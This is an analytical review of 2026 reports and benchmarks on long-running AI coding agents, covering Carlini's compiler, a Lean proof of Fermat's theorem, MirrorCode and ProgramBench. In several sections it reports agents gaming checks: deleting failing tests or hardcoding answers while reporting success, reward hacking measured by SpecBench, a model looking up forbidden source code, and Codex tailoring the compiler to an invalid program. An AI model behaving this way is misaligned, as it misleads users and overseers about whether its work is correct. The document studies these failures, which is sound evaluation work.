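Regehr ran YARPGen until it exposed a compiler bug, then shrank the failing program to a few lines. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to fix the bug, giving it only the short program and access to good compilers for comparison. After 11 fixes, the compiler correctly compiled about 200,000 more programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith overnight. With no failures in 200,000 attempts, the true failure rate on such programs is probably below 1.5 in 100,000.

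Regehr pointed out that this result was far from guaranteed, because the compiler could have been so specialised for its original tests that no small set of repairs would have helped. Lattner was right that the released code had gaps its tests didn't cover, but they were easy to fix, at least for the kinds of program these tools generate. Regehr compared the gaps to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard closely, and he couldn't recall ever finding one like them in GCC. He wrote that for people who work on production compilers, CCC "isn't even a useful prototype".

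### The stall

Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed. New features and bug fixes kept breaking code that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

This looks like the complexity limit that Ruthenis described, and newer models still have the problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own earlier code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved only 18.5% of tasks in full.

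But the project stalled far beyond one day of human work, and each model had gotten further than the last. Carlini had used the same project to test the whole Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini had more practice at writing tests by then, which may explain some of this progress, but probably not all of it.

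Regehr's repairs suggest that the stall also depended on the feedback the agents received. His model got one tiny failing program at a time and made 11 successful repairs, apparently without damaging the rest of the compiler. This is only partial evidence, because fixing a wrong number conversion is much easier than adding a compact 16-bit code generator, and Regehr didn't report building Linux again afterwards. He also had to step in once, when a shortened program broke the rules of C and so had no correct result. Codex made a bad change to the compiler to suit that program, and Regehr noticed and discarded it.

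### How much the project counts

The project is hard to reconcile with a simple compounding-error argument. Under Ord's original half-life model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have essentially no chance of finishing a job of 100 working days, or about 800 hours. The agents did most of the work because tests caught their mistakes and later sessions repaired them.

The agents' work was also more than a set of a thousand unrelated short jobs, because each new part had to fit what earlier sessions had built, as with the features of a chat application. Carlini found the way to divide the kernel problem, but the agents chose nearly all the other tasks themselves.

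METR scores a task as a success or a failure, and Carlini's compiler, scored strictly, would fail because it missed several of its own requirements. The project therefore can't be counted as a completed months-long task, even though the completed part would have taken a person far longer than a day. It is also only one project, and Carlini didn't report whether he had abandoned other attempts with Opus 4.6.

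The job was also unusually familiar to Claude, which had almost certainly seen GCC and LLVM in training. Carlini called it a clean-room project because the agents had no internet access, but the term usually means that the programmers haven't seen the product they are recreating. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Familiarity with existing compilers helps explain how one early commit could lay out the whole design, but it explains much less about the debugging, because no training text could describe the bugs in a compiler that didn't exist yet.

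The project probably shows that agents in early 2026 could carry out months of work when an expert built and maintained a nearly perfect verifier for them. It is strong evidence against a one-day limit on that kind of work, but much weaker evidence about projects where nobody can write the tests in advance, or where no expert is watching in case all the agents get stuck on the same bug.

### Later compilers

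Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of Carlini's project with a newer model. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task among its 20 long benchmark tasks, asking an agent to build a C compiler in Rust that agrees with GCC on 896 tests. No agent solved 30% of the 20 tasks. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), Rinard checked Axon, another compiler that an agent had written under a developer's supervision, for the fault that worried Lattner. He found no evidence that the agent had tailored Axon to the small set of programs used during development. Carlini's project also became a point of reference for other large programs, including Ginux, an operating-system kernel that Gregory Kurtzer built with a coding agent in October, according to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux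 10* (2026).

The most similar project is much smaller. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) gave a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 an empty project and asked for a simple operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker to build it. Monperrus set the goals, answered a few questions and wrote no code. The three tools took 6.2 hours of agent activity over four days and came to about 6,400 lines.

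This agent finished an assembler and a linker, which Carlini's agents had not got working reliably by the time of his announcement. But its compiler handles only the C features that the project needed, and it could not build Linux. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in results came from the model and how much from the easier task.

The agent also wrote its own tests, whereas Carlini had supplied most of the tests for his project. In one test, GCC compiled the new compiler. That first version then compiled its own source code to make a second version, which compiled the same code to make a third. The second and third had to match byte for byte, and they did.

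The project's tests were not always reliable. Of the 127 faults that Monperrus found in its record, 12 were in the tests and the tools around them, and the worst made a test report success after a failure. Another 45 were in the system itself and produced no error message. In one case, the compiler miscalculated positions in a list, but it made the same mistake when writing the list and when reading it, so everything appeared to work. The agent discovered the bug only when one of its programs had to read a list that the Linux kernel had written.

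## Reports by companies, researchers and individual developers from February to December 2026

Carlini kept improving the tests for his compiler, while Monperrus's agent wrote its own tests and sometimes got them wrong. The later reports from 2026 also differ in how the work is checked. They range from a mathematical proof, where a program can check every step, to ordinary products, where a person usually still reads each change and decides whether to accept it.

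### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof is in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has been writing a Lean version since 2024. The work is slow because a Lean proof must include every step, even those that human authors skip as obvious.

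Dozens of agents worked from 7 to 17 August, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced six billion tokens and about 13 million lines of Lean, of which about 2.5 million were generated boilerplate. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, so the agents produced about 200,000 tokens per theorem, roughly three times the number in an average session of the compiler project.

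The agents divided the work through Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group led by Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. The group's lab, DAPLab (2026), describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. For example, an agent can prove a theorem by assuming three simpler statements, which the platform then lists as open tasks for other agents. Once agents prove all three, the original theorem counts as proved.

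Several attempts without this platform failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed or how long they ran, but it reports that they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. That is around 700,000 lines, so the successful run seems to have had a considerable head start. The agents also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another public project.

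People contributed very little mathematics during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. This helped somewhat, because an agent facing thousands of open statements has to decide which ones matter. The biggest human contribution was Wiles's argument, from decades earlier. The agents followed a published exposition of it, so they knew from the start that the overall route worked.

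The agents still had to change their plans. On the third day, one agent dropped its approach to a lemma after another agent found a mistake in it. On the ninth day, the agents discovered that a statement in one branch was false, corrected it, and proved the whole branch within three hours. These examples come from excerpts that Claude mostly chose itself, and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them. They are still better evidence of replanning than the restarts Prabaker and Wilson saw in runs of a few hours, because the agents were revising parts of a project that was already days old and contained thousands of theorems.

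The task length was almost certainly years. Buzzard's project is funded from October 2024 to September 2029, and it plans to assume some of the deep results that Claude's agents proved. However, his team is writing general mathematics for other people to reuse, which takes longer than proving only the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. The five years are therefore only a rough guide to how long a person would need for Claude's version.

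### What the proof checker could and couldn't check

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, however convincing the agent's explanation is. An agent can fill a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", but Lean tracks these placeholders, and the final build would have failed if any had remained.

If each of the 29,511 theorems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all of them were correct would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about one in seven trillion. With the kernel, an agent can fail at a theorem a hundred times, which uses time and tokens but doesn't harm the rest of the proof.

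The kernel can't determine which statements are worth proving. If an agent posts a false lemma, Lean will never accept a proof of it, but other agents may spend days looking for one. Agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, however, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent found the counterexample.

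The goal also has to be stated correctly. If someone accidentally wrote a version of Fermat's theorem that applied only when *n* was both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no such *n* exists. Anthropic's team ran a separate tool to confirm that the agents had proved the statement in a short reference file. A mathematician can read that statement in a few seconds, but nobody could check the standards for a web browser that way, because they run to thousands of pages.

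Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the team needed further checks after the platform marked the theorem as proved. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems, and a day later it built them as one project. It also ran the proof through nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a second checker is useful. It describes a bug that Trail of Bits, a security company, found in Lean, which made a short, bogus proof of the same theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A single bug is much less likely to make two programs written by different people accept a false proof, so the Lean bug is not a good reason to doubt Claude's proof.

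The checkers also don't measure how well a proof is written. Two weeks after the run, Claude itself judged that this one would fail most of the mechanical entry rules of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are identical to another, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The published code has no comments. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to 5,672 of its proof files.

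Buzzard was more positive about reuse, telling Anthropic that results like this were now robust enough for others to build on. Both views seem reasonable, since someone can rely on a theorem without wanting to maintain its proof. However, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Buzzard did not think the result had taught anyone new mathematics.

The formalisation of Fermat's theorem is probably the strongest single case against a day-long ceiling in 2026. The agents finished the task, it was far longer than a day, and anyone with a large enough computer can check the result. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, also well known, in three days. But formalising an existing proof is about as favourable to agents as a long task can be.

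### Rewriting code that already exists

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, but a team rewriting a working program can at least compare the new version with the old one. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, summarised an OpenAI customer story about Asana, which makes project-management software. Asana had written many of its tests with Enzyme, a tool that was no longer actively maintained, and needed to rewrite them for a newer one. It had estimated that the work would take a team at least five years and cost about $6 million. Up to four Codex agents did it in two weeks for about $12,000.

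The five-sentence instructions worked better than a more structured setup that Asana had tried first. An engineer checked on the agents twice a day and reviewed every change. Moore's summary box describes the week and a half spent on the job as "agent work", but the article describes it as the total engineering effort. If the article is right, Asana's engineers put in about three-quarters of one person's time over the two weeks.

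The five-year estimate is also weak evidence of how long a task the agents could complete. People can rewrite most tests separately, so the work was closer to METR's thousand one-hour problems than to a single five-year problem. The savings may be real, but they come mainly from doing many short tasks cheaply.

A test rewritten by an agent has to pass on the existing application, but a test that checks nothing would also pass. Mutation testing is one way to find such tests. A tool introduces small faults into the program, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", and counts how many the tests detect. Moore doesn't mention Asana doing this, so the engineer's review may have been the main protection against weaker tests.

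An undated post by an independent developer, *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, describes a longer run with a single lead agent. The agent worked for 42 hours and 17 minutes on reorganising the code of the developer's own AI harness. The developer already had strong tests and a detailed plan, and the work included reviews at checkpoints. The run was half a day longer than the one in Anthropic's best-known claim of 2025, but it is about as hard to evaluate because the developer kept the product's details private.

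### Harness-of-Harness: a controlled comparison

All of these are reports of one success each. Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did something more useful and compared the same models with and without a long-running harness. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, tested a system that runs an existing coding agent in a repeating loop of planning, coding and testing:

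1. A planner reads the requirements, the current program and the last test report. It chooses one small addition or repair and writes down what has to keep working.
2. A developer makes the change and tests it while working. Only the developer may edit the program.
3. A tester gets a frozen copy. It uses the program as a customer would, inspects the code, and reports what works, what fails and what it could not confirm.

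The same model fills all three roles. It starts afresh each time, and the harness passes on the program and the test report. The tester can't quietly fix a fault it finds or change the program to suit the test.

After three loops, results on three benchmarks were 52% better on average than those of the agents alone. That average covers nine combinations of model and benchmark, with gains from 10% to 83%. The strongest setup, Codex with GPT-5.5, had the smallest gain, on a benchmark in which agents recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy.

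Some of the gain came from giving the agent more turns, which was also a problem in Anthropic's comparison of its three-agent harness with a single agent. But Yan and colleagues also ran Codex alone for two and three passes on 45 tasks from a video game benchmark, asking it each time to keep developing. The table gives the average score out of 100 and the millions of tokens used per task.

| Passes | Codex alone | Tokens | With the loop | Tokens |
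|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.6 | 59.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 4.6 | 64.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 71.5 | 8.4 |

Two extra passes improved Codex alone by about 9 points, around 40% of the full 22-point gain. The loop accounts for the other 13 points. A single loop also scored slightly higher than three ordinary passes while using less than half as many tokens.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to test their effect. Keeping the first plan throughout lowered performance by 8.1 points, hiding the test results from the planner lowered it by 6.3, and rebuilding the game from scratch in every loop lowered it by 7.9. These results suggest that agents benefit from revising their plans after failures, a factor that Ord's original half-life model leaves out.

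There is less evidence for longer runs. On one benchmark, the researchers continued for ten loops and measured how often each version beat another version chosen at random. The rate rose from 39% after three loops to 73% after ten, with a peak of 76% after nine. Later versions were therefore usually better than earlier ones, but win rates can't show how much better, or whether any version was good enough to use.

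### Seventy loops on one game

The same researchers also had the system build a first-person shooter called Fusepoint over several days, with Codex running GPT-5.6-Sol. This was a showcase, with no comparison run. The agents started with an empty folder and a detailed requirements document for a five-minute bomb-disposal mission with 18 enemies in groups of three, five and ten. People had also given them tools for running the game engine and obtaining artwork, and written guidance on testing and visual style.

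During the run, people intervened only to restore network or API access. After 70 loops, the game had a story, working combat, sound and two endings. The developer had fixed 65 of the 81 problems the tester had recorded, so calling the game "complete" is a slight overstatement.

Seventeen problems came back after the tester had confirmed a fix, because later changes broke the same behaviour. Regressions like these also stalled Carlini's compiler, but here the list of open problems had begun to shrink by the end. The record of old problems probably helped, since it showed the planner what had failed before and how the developer had fixed it.

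Fusepoint is useful evidence that agents can keep improving a program for days without direction. It is less clear how long the task would have taken a person, because the researchers give no estimate. An experienced developer might need a few weeks or several months to make a five-minute game, depending on how much artwork already exists and how polished the result has to be. The controlled results stop at ten loops, so nobody knows how Codex alone would have done with the same budget as the 70-loop run.

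### OpenAI's million-line product

OpenAI built a much larger program with people involved throughout. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that a team started in late August 2025 under the rule that people would write no code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. The team had grown from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

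The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the main code. They averaged around 670 lines each. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. At his figure of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, the engineers worked about 430 days between them, so writing the code by hand might have taken about 4,300 days, or about 20 years of one person's work. That person would have written around 230 lines a day, which is plausible. But the estimate comes from the company that sells Codex, and outsiders can't inspect the product.

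Engineers broke larger goals into pieces, described each piece to Codex and decided what to do next, so the agents did not do a 20-year task on their own. The project is better evidence of what a team can do by directing agents than of the longest task an agent can complete. Early progress was slow because the agents lacked tools and clear structure. When the agents failed, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex build it. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

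The engineers gave Codex many ways to check its work. It could start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it in a browser and search its logs. Automated checks enforced limits on which parts of the program could depend on which others, and their error messages included instructions for fixing violations. Agents reviewed one another's changes, and human review was optional.

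The code still got worse despite these checks. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team later wrote down its standards and had agents regularly look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

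Copying existing code can compound an error without causing any test to fail. If the first screen reads customer data without checking its format, Codex may copy that approach into the next 50 screens, and all of them will work until the format changes. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the program's structure will stay coherent over several years. He also reports that Codex can now complete some features from a single prompt, but warns that this depends heavily on the tools his team built and may not work elsewhere.

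### Where individual developers still review

*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software site martinfowler.com, argued in response to Lopopolo's post that a good harness should direct human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. Developers who run agents for long periods on their own projects have mostly done this by keeping control over what gets merged.

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a Mac mini that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight of his projects. An orchestrating agent looks for broken builds, failed tests, his review comments and open requests, in that order. It gives each task to a worker with a fresh copy of the code. A separate model then reviews the change without seeing the worker's reasoning, and the worker keeps fixing problems until the reviewer finds none.

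Holloran reviews each change only after it passes the automatic checks. The agents use an account that can't approve or merge anything, and they list questions for him to decide in a file. In one run in November, they opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 within a few hours. He can have spent only a few minutes on each, so the 92% acceptance rate is encouraging but doesn't show that 92% of the changes were correct.

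"Five months" is how long the arrangement has existed. The runs start four or five hours apart, so none lasts longer than that if each finishes before the next begins. Only a collection of notes continues across the months. The orchestrator has written 98 notes about things that went wrong, including some that correct earlier notes. Anthropic's and Huntley's harnesses also rely on files for memory, and errors can persist in long-lived files as easily as accurate information.

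Blake (2026), in *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project*, used a similar arrangement for one month. Codex planned and reviewed the work and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, but Blake read every change before merging it. He didn't measure the agents' output, but they rebuilt nearly all of the previous version of his application, with one substantial feature missing, and added many new features.

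Blake found that the agents usually handled ordinary use correctly but made mistakes in unusual cases, such as time zones or a network connection that dropped mid-operation. The code looked right and passed the tests the agents had written. When two different models reviewed each other's work, they caught many of these mistakes before he saw them. The agents also kept adding layers and options that seemed reasonable individually but made the program heavier, until he began telling them in nearly every task to keep the change small.

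Ordinary use seems to consist mostly of work like this, with sessions of hours at most. The 2.5 hours that OpenAI's median employee ran Codex in a day may also combine several separate jobs. Reported run times are becoming less informative, because since August Cursor's agents have been able to sleep until something happens, such as a comment on a pull request. An agent could therefore pursue one goal for a week while working for only an hour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) also promoted the ability to redirect the model while it works, so a developer can steer an agent constantly throughout a two-day run.

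### Whether long runs only seem to succeed

Jason Gorman, who trains programmers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that most success stories have a simpler explanation, which he calls "silent failing". He says agents often fail at a task but report success, sometimes after deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer directly into the code. Later tasks then build on the broken work, and if nobody checks carefully, the run looks like a success because the agent kept going to the end. Gorman maintains that there is no corroborated evidence of anyone achieving reliable autonomy on long tasks.

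He writes that mutation testing usually reveals a high chance of broken code, but his post gives no results from any project. A deliberate fault that the tests miss also shows only that the tests have a gap. The real code there may still be correct, although a silent failure could go undetected.

Gorman names two examples, Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler, and says they "didn't work". That is too strong, since Willison got the browser to display readable pages and the compiler built a working Linux kernel. However, both projects have the kind of failure Gorman describes. For example, the browser's rendering loop is nonstandard, and the compiler accepts faulty C programs.

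He does not mention the Fermat proof, which Anthropic had announced more than a month earlier. The proof directly counters his claim about corroboration, because Buzzard reviewed it and an independent checker accepted all of it. It doesn't fully counter his claim about reliability, because several attempts failed before one worked and nobody has published a success rate.

An agent's reliability may matter less when the verifier is strong, because the main drawback of an unreliable agent is then the cost of extra attempts. If an agent succeeds at a long task one time in ten, a developer with a perfect verifier can discard the failures and retry until an attempt succeeds. But if the verifier mistakenly passes 5% of failures, then in a hundred attempts it will accept the ten correct results and four or five broken ones, so about 31% of what it accepts will be broken. If it passes 30% of failures,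 that share rises to 73%.

This calculation depends heavily on the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeds nine times in ten and the verifier passes 5% of failures, fewer than 1% of accepted results are broken. Gorman's objection is most serious for tasks near the limit of what agents can do, and companies' most impressive demonstrations also come from such tasks. The objection is weak against the Fermat proof but stronger against Fusepoint, where the tester was the same model as the developer and may have missed the same things, and against any product whose agents wrote the only tests.

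Hidden tests give a rough idea of how much such checks miss. Yan and colleagues had agents recreate existing programs, and the benchmark's graders then ran tests that the agents had never seen. After three loops and three examinations by its own tester, the best setup passed an average of 66.5% of these tests. Some of the failures were probably features that the agents knew they hadn't finished, since the researchers stopped them after a fixed number of loops. The rest would be silent failures in Gorman's sense, but the pass rate alone doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

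## Outside tests of long coding runs in 2026

Company showcases can't settle Gorman's complaint about silent failures, because the company picks the project, often writes the correctness checks during the run, and decides which run to publish. In 2026, several groups built benchmarks for long coding tasks that remove most of these choices. The designers fix the tasks before any agent starts, usually give each model several attempts, hide some or all of the tests, and publish the failures.

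Hidden tests matter because an agent that can see every test can write code that passes only those tests. *SpecBench* (2026), from the company Weco AI, measures how much this happens. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine them. An agent building a database might see one test for selecting rows, one for joining tables and one for grouping results, while a hidden test needs all three in a single query. *SpecBench* treats the drop from the visible score to the hidden one as a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the tests without doing what the user wanted. Some of the drop may come from ordinary mistakes, since features are harder to get right in combination, but the user still gets a broken program.

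Models can also cheat on tests by getting outside help. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, asked models to rebuild existing programs. In one trial, they gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. On 36% of tasks, a majority of nine AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating. The most common offence by far was looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models, so the researchers thought it better to block internet access than to police it.

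### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode is the benchmark most like the compiler project. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, developed it with METR, which also funded it. Rein announced preliminary results for METR in April (*MirrorCode*, 2026), and Epoch AI released the full benchmark in June.

Each task starts with a working command-line program, which takes typed commands and prints text. The agent gets the program's documentation and a set of example tests. It can run the program on any input, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. It must write a new program that prints exactly the same output as the original, including the error messages. The 25 programs include small Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression.

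Epoch AI tests each program with hundreds or thousands of inputs and hides 34% of the tests on average. The agent can check its code against the visible tests at any time. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test, visible and hidden.

The simplest way to cheat would be to write a program that secretly calls the original. Epoch AI prevents this by scoring the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. A program that only stores the right answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. In a trial where Epoch AI told agents to cheat if they could, none succeeded.

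The harness is much simpler than Cursor's or Carlini's. One agent works with a command line, a text editor and compaction, without separate planners or workers. No person adds tests or changes the instructions during the run. A success is therefore better evidence about the model itself than one by a swarm whose designers spent weeks adjusting it.

For the results released in June, attempts had no time limit, and each had a budget of one billion tokens except on the largest programs. The leaderboard that Epoch AI now updates is harder because it includes only the 15 medium and large programs. The agent must write each program in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and the much less common Ada. Each model attempts each of the 30 tasks three times, for a total of 90 runs, and each run can use up to ten billion tokens and last up to seven days.

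### Rebuilding gotree in 14 hours

The best-known result comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Gotree is a toolkit for working with the evolutionary trees that biologists use to show how species are related. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it.

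At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of human work, or 6 to 49 times the agent's run time. The human figure is an estimate with a wide range, but the task is longer than a day even at the low end, which is ten working days.

However, gotree, one of the strongest results of the year, scores zero under MirrorCode's rule that every test must pass. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. A biologist would probably never notice the error.

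The result also held across more than one run. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper, which reports that both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. Neither the browser nor the compiler project includes comparable repeat runs.

### The 19-day run

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes an attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest tasks that ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites the same run as an example of MirrorCode's generous budgets, noting that many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. Neither account gives the run's outcome.

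The run probably failed. According to The Decoder, no model fully solved any program in MirrorCode's largest category, and the run's task presumably belongs there, since Epoch AI calls it "one of the largest". The agent may still have come close, because models that fail a MirrorCode task typically pass at least 90% of its tests.

The 19-day (456-hour) run lasted about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much, or $5.70 an hour compared with $18. The agent may have spent more of its time waiting for slow tests, or it may have used a cheaper model. Ranking the two runs by duration would put the 19-day run, which probably failed, far ahead of the gotree run, which nearly succeeded.

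### Results across the 25 programs

At the June release, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The results look somewhat better when each program is judged by the best run of any model. Clark reports that 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The other four never reached 99%. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Publishing only the successes could raise the reported success rate from 56% to 68%. That difference is smaller than the one METR found for its composite agent in 2025, perhaps because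 many MirrorCode programs were either easy for Opus 4.7 or too hard for every model.

The overall score doesn't show how results varied with program size. If the 56% weighs all 25 programs equally, it is equivalent to solving 14 of them. Even if Opus 4.7 solved all ten small programs every time, it must have solved the equivalent of about four of the other 15, or 27%. The current leaderboard covers only those 15, so a model could score much lower than 56% on it without having become worse.

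The June scores also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable models, so they are best read as a minimum for what agents could do by late 2026. Progress on individual programs was already fast. In April, Opus 4.6 had failed to rebuild Pkl, Apple's configuration language, within a limit of one billion tokens, or about $550. By June, the paper listed Pkl among the programs Opus 4.7 had successfully rebuilt. The Pkl rebuild may have been near-perfect rather than perfect, since the paper describes the gotree rebuild in the same words.

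### Whether the agents remembered the code

All the programs that Epoch AI has published are open source, so models have probably seen much of the original code in training. If an agent succeeds because it remembers how gotree works, its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a new program of the same size. The same doubt applies to Carlini's compiler, which had GCC and LLVM as examples.

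Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. If memorisation were the main explanation, agents should mostly have rebuilt the programs that showed signs of it and failed on the others. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

The choice of languages gives some further protection. An agent that writes gotree in Ada can't copy the Go code line by line, although it could still reuse a remembered design. Yang and colleagues tried something similar in ProgramBench by forbidding models to use the original program's language. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The two Opus models may have done worse because they could rely less on remembered code, or because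 they had to give up a more suitable language.

Some of MirrorCode's tests come from the original programs' public test suites, so models could have seen those as well. That would make hiding the tests less effective, but other tests use real-world data or come from a language model. Memorization probably made the agents faster and improved their designs, but it seems unlikely to explain how they matched thousands of exact outputs in several languages.

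### How much MirrorCode resembles real work

A more serious objection is that programmers rarely have a finished copy of the program they are writing. MirrorCode's agents could answer any question about what their program should do by running the original. Someone building a new product has to ask customers, who may not know, or make a decision that may prove wrong months later. The closest real projects are migrations, such as Asana's test rewrite or Cursor's move from Solid to React.

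METR had hoped to get more long tasks from the MirrorCode project. A METR researcher later said that MirrorCode's tasks weren't representative of those in METR's existing suite, and that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark while the team was still developing it.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's June newsletter argued that most of the tasks are just collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time with little need for an overall design. The figures for gotree give this argument some support. Spread over 40 commands, the estimated 80 to 680 hours come to 2 to 17 hours per command. If the commands were unrelated, gotree would be closer to METR's thousand mathematics problems than to one long task.

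However, the commands all work on the same kind of data and presumably share the code that reads, stores and writes the trees, so a mistake in that code would break many commands. Epoch AI points out that the agent has to design the structure of the whole program, because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Pkl answers the objection better than gotree does, because users can combine a language's features in ways its programmers never planned. It is also larger, at 61,000 lines.

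MirrorCode is harder than ordinary work in one respect, because the agent must copy the original program's bugs as well as its features. A programmer who attempted some of the tasks for the project didn't recall ever getting a perfect score. For a few of the less polished programs, he had to break up a clean design to reproduce odd results. A customer who wanted a replacement for gotree wouldn't want its bugs copied. The strict scores may therefore understate how often agents produce something useful when they have a reference program to copy, while being a much weaker guide to projects without one.

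### Why ProgramBench began at zero

ProgramBench, which researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026, sets almost the same kind of task, but its results were completely different. Nine models tried to rebuild 200 programs, and none fully solved a single one. Yan and colleagues' loop of planning, coding and testing also helped the strongest model least on this kind of task. The table compares the two benchmarks at release.

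| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | One billion tokens, except on the largest programs | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Cost for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Fully solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Strict scoring explains some of the zeros. Both benchmarks require every test to pass, and the median ProgramBench task has 770 of them. If an agent had a 99% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would pass all 770 about 0.04% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it would do so 46% of the time. But most attempts failed more than a few tests. Opus 4.7, the best of the nine, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

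The size of the programs doesn't explain much either. Programs in ProgramBench range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, and the large ones include the video program FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median is 8,635 lines, about half the size of gotree. A programmer could plausibly write the 212-line program in a day. Since the agents failed at the shortest tasks as well as the longest, the scores of zero are poor evidence for a limit at one day of human work.

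The budget looks like a better explanation, since Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task. But the limits didn't force it to stop so soon on ProgramBench. These agents mostly seem to have decided that they were finished, as Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls to the model out of 1,000 available steps and GPT-5.4 averaged only 16.

ProgramBench's hidden tests probably encouraged agents to stop too soon. MirrorCode agents can see failing tests, which show that work remains and where to look. A ProgramBench agent can compare its program with the original on any input, but it has to come up with the input itself. If it never tries a file with a missing last line, it won't discover that the original handles one differently. Agents in Anthropic's early harnesses also declared the work finished too soon, and a list of unfinished features helped. Yang and colleagues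 deliberately used a minimal harness to compare models fairly, so their results don't show how much a better one would have raised the scores.

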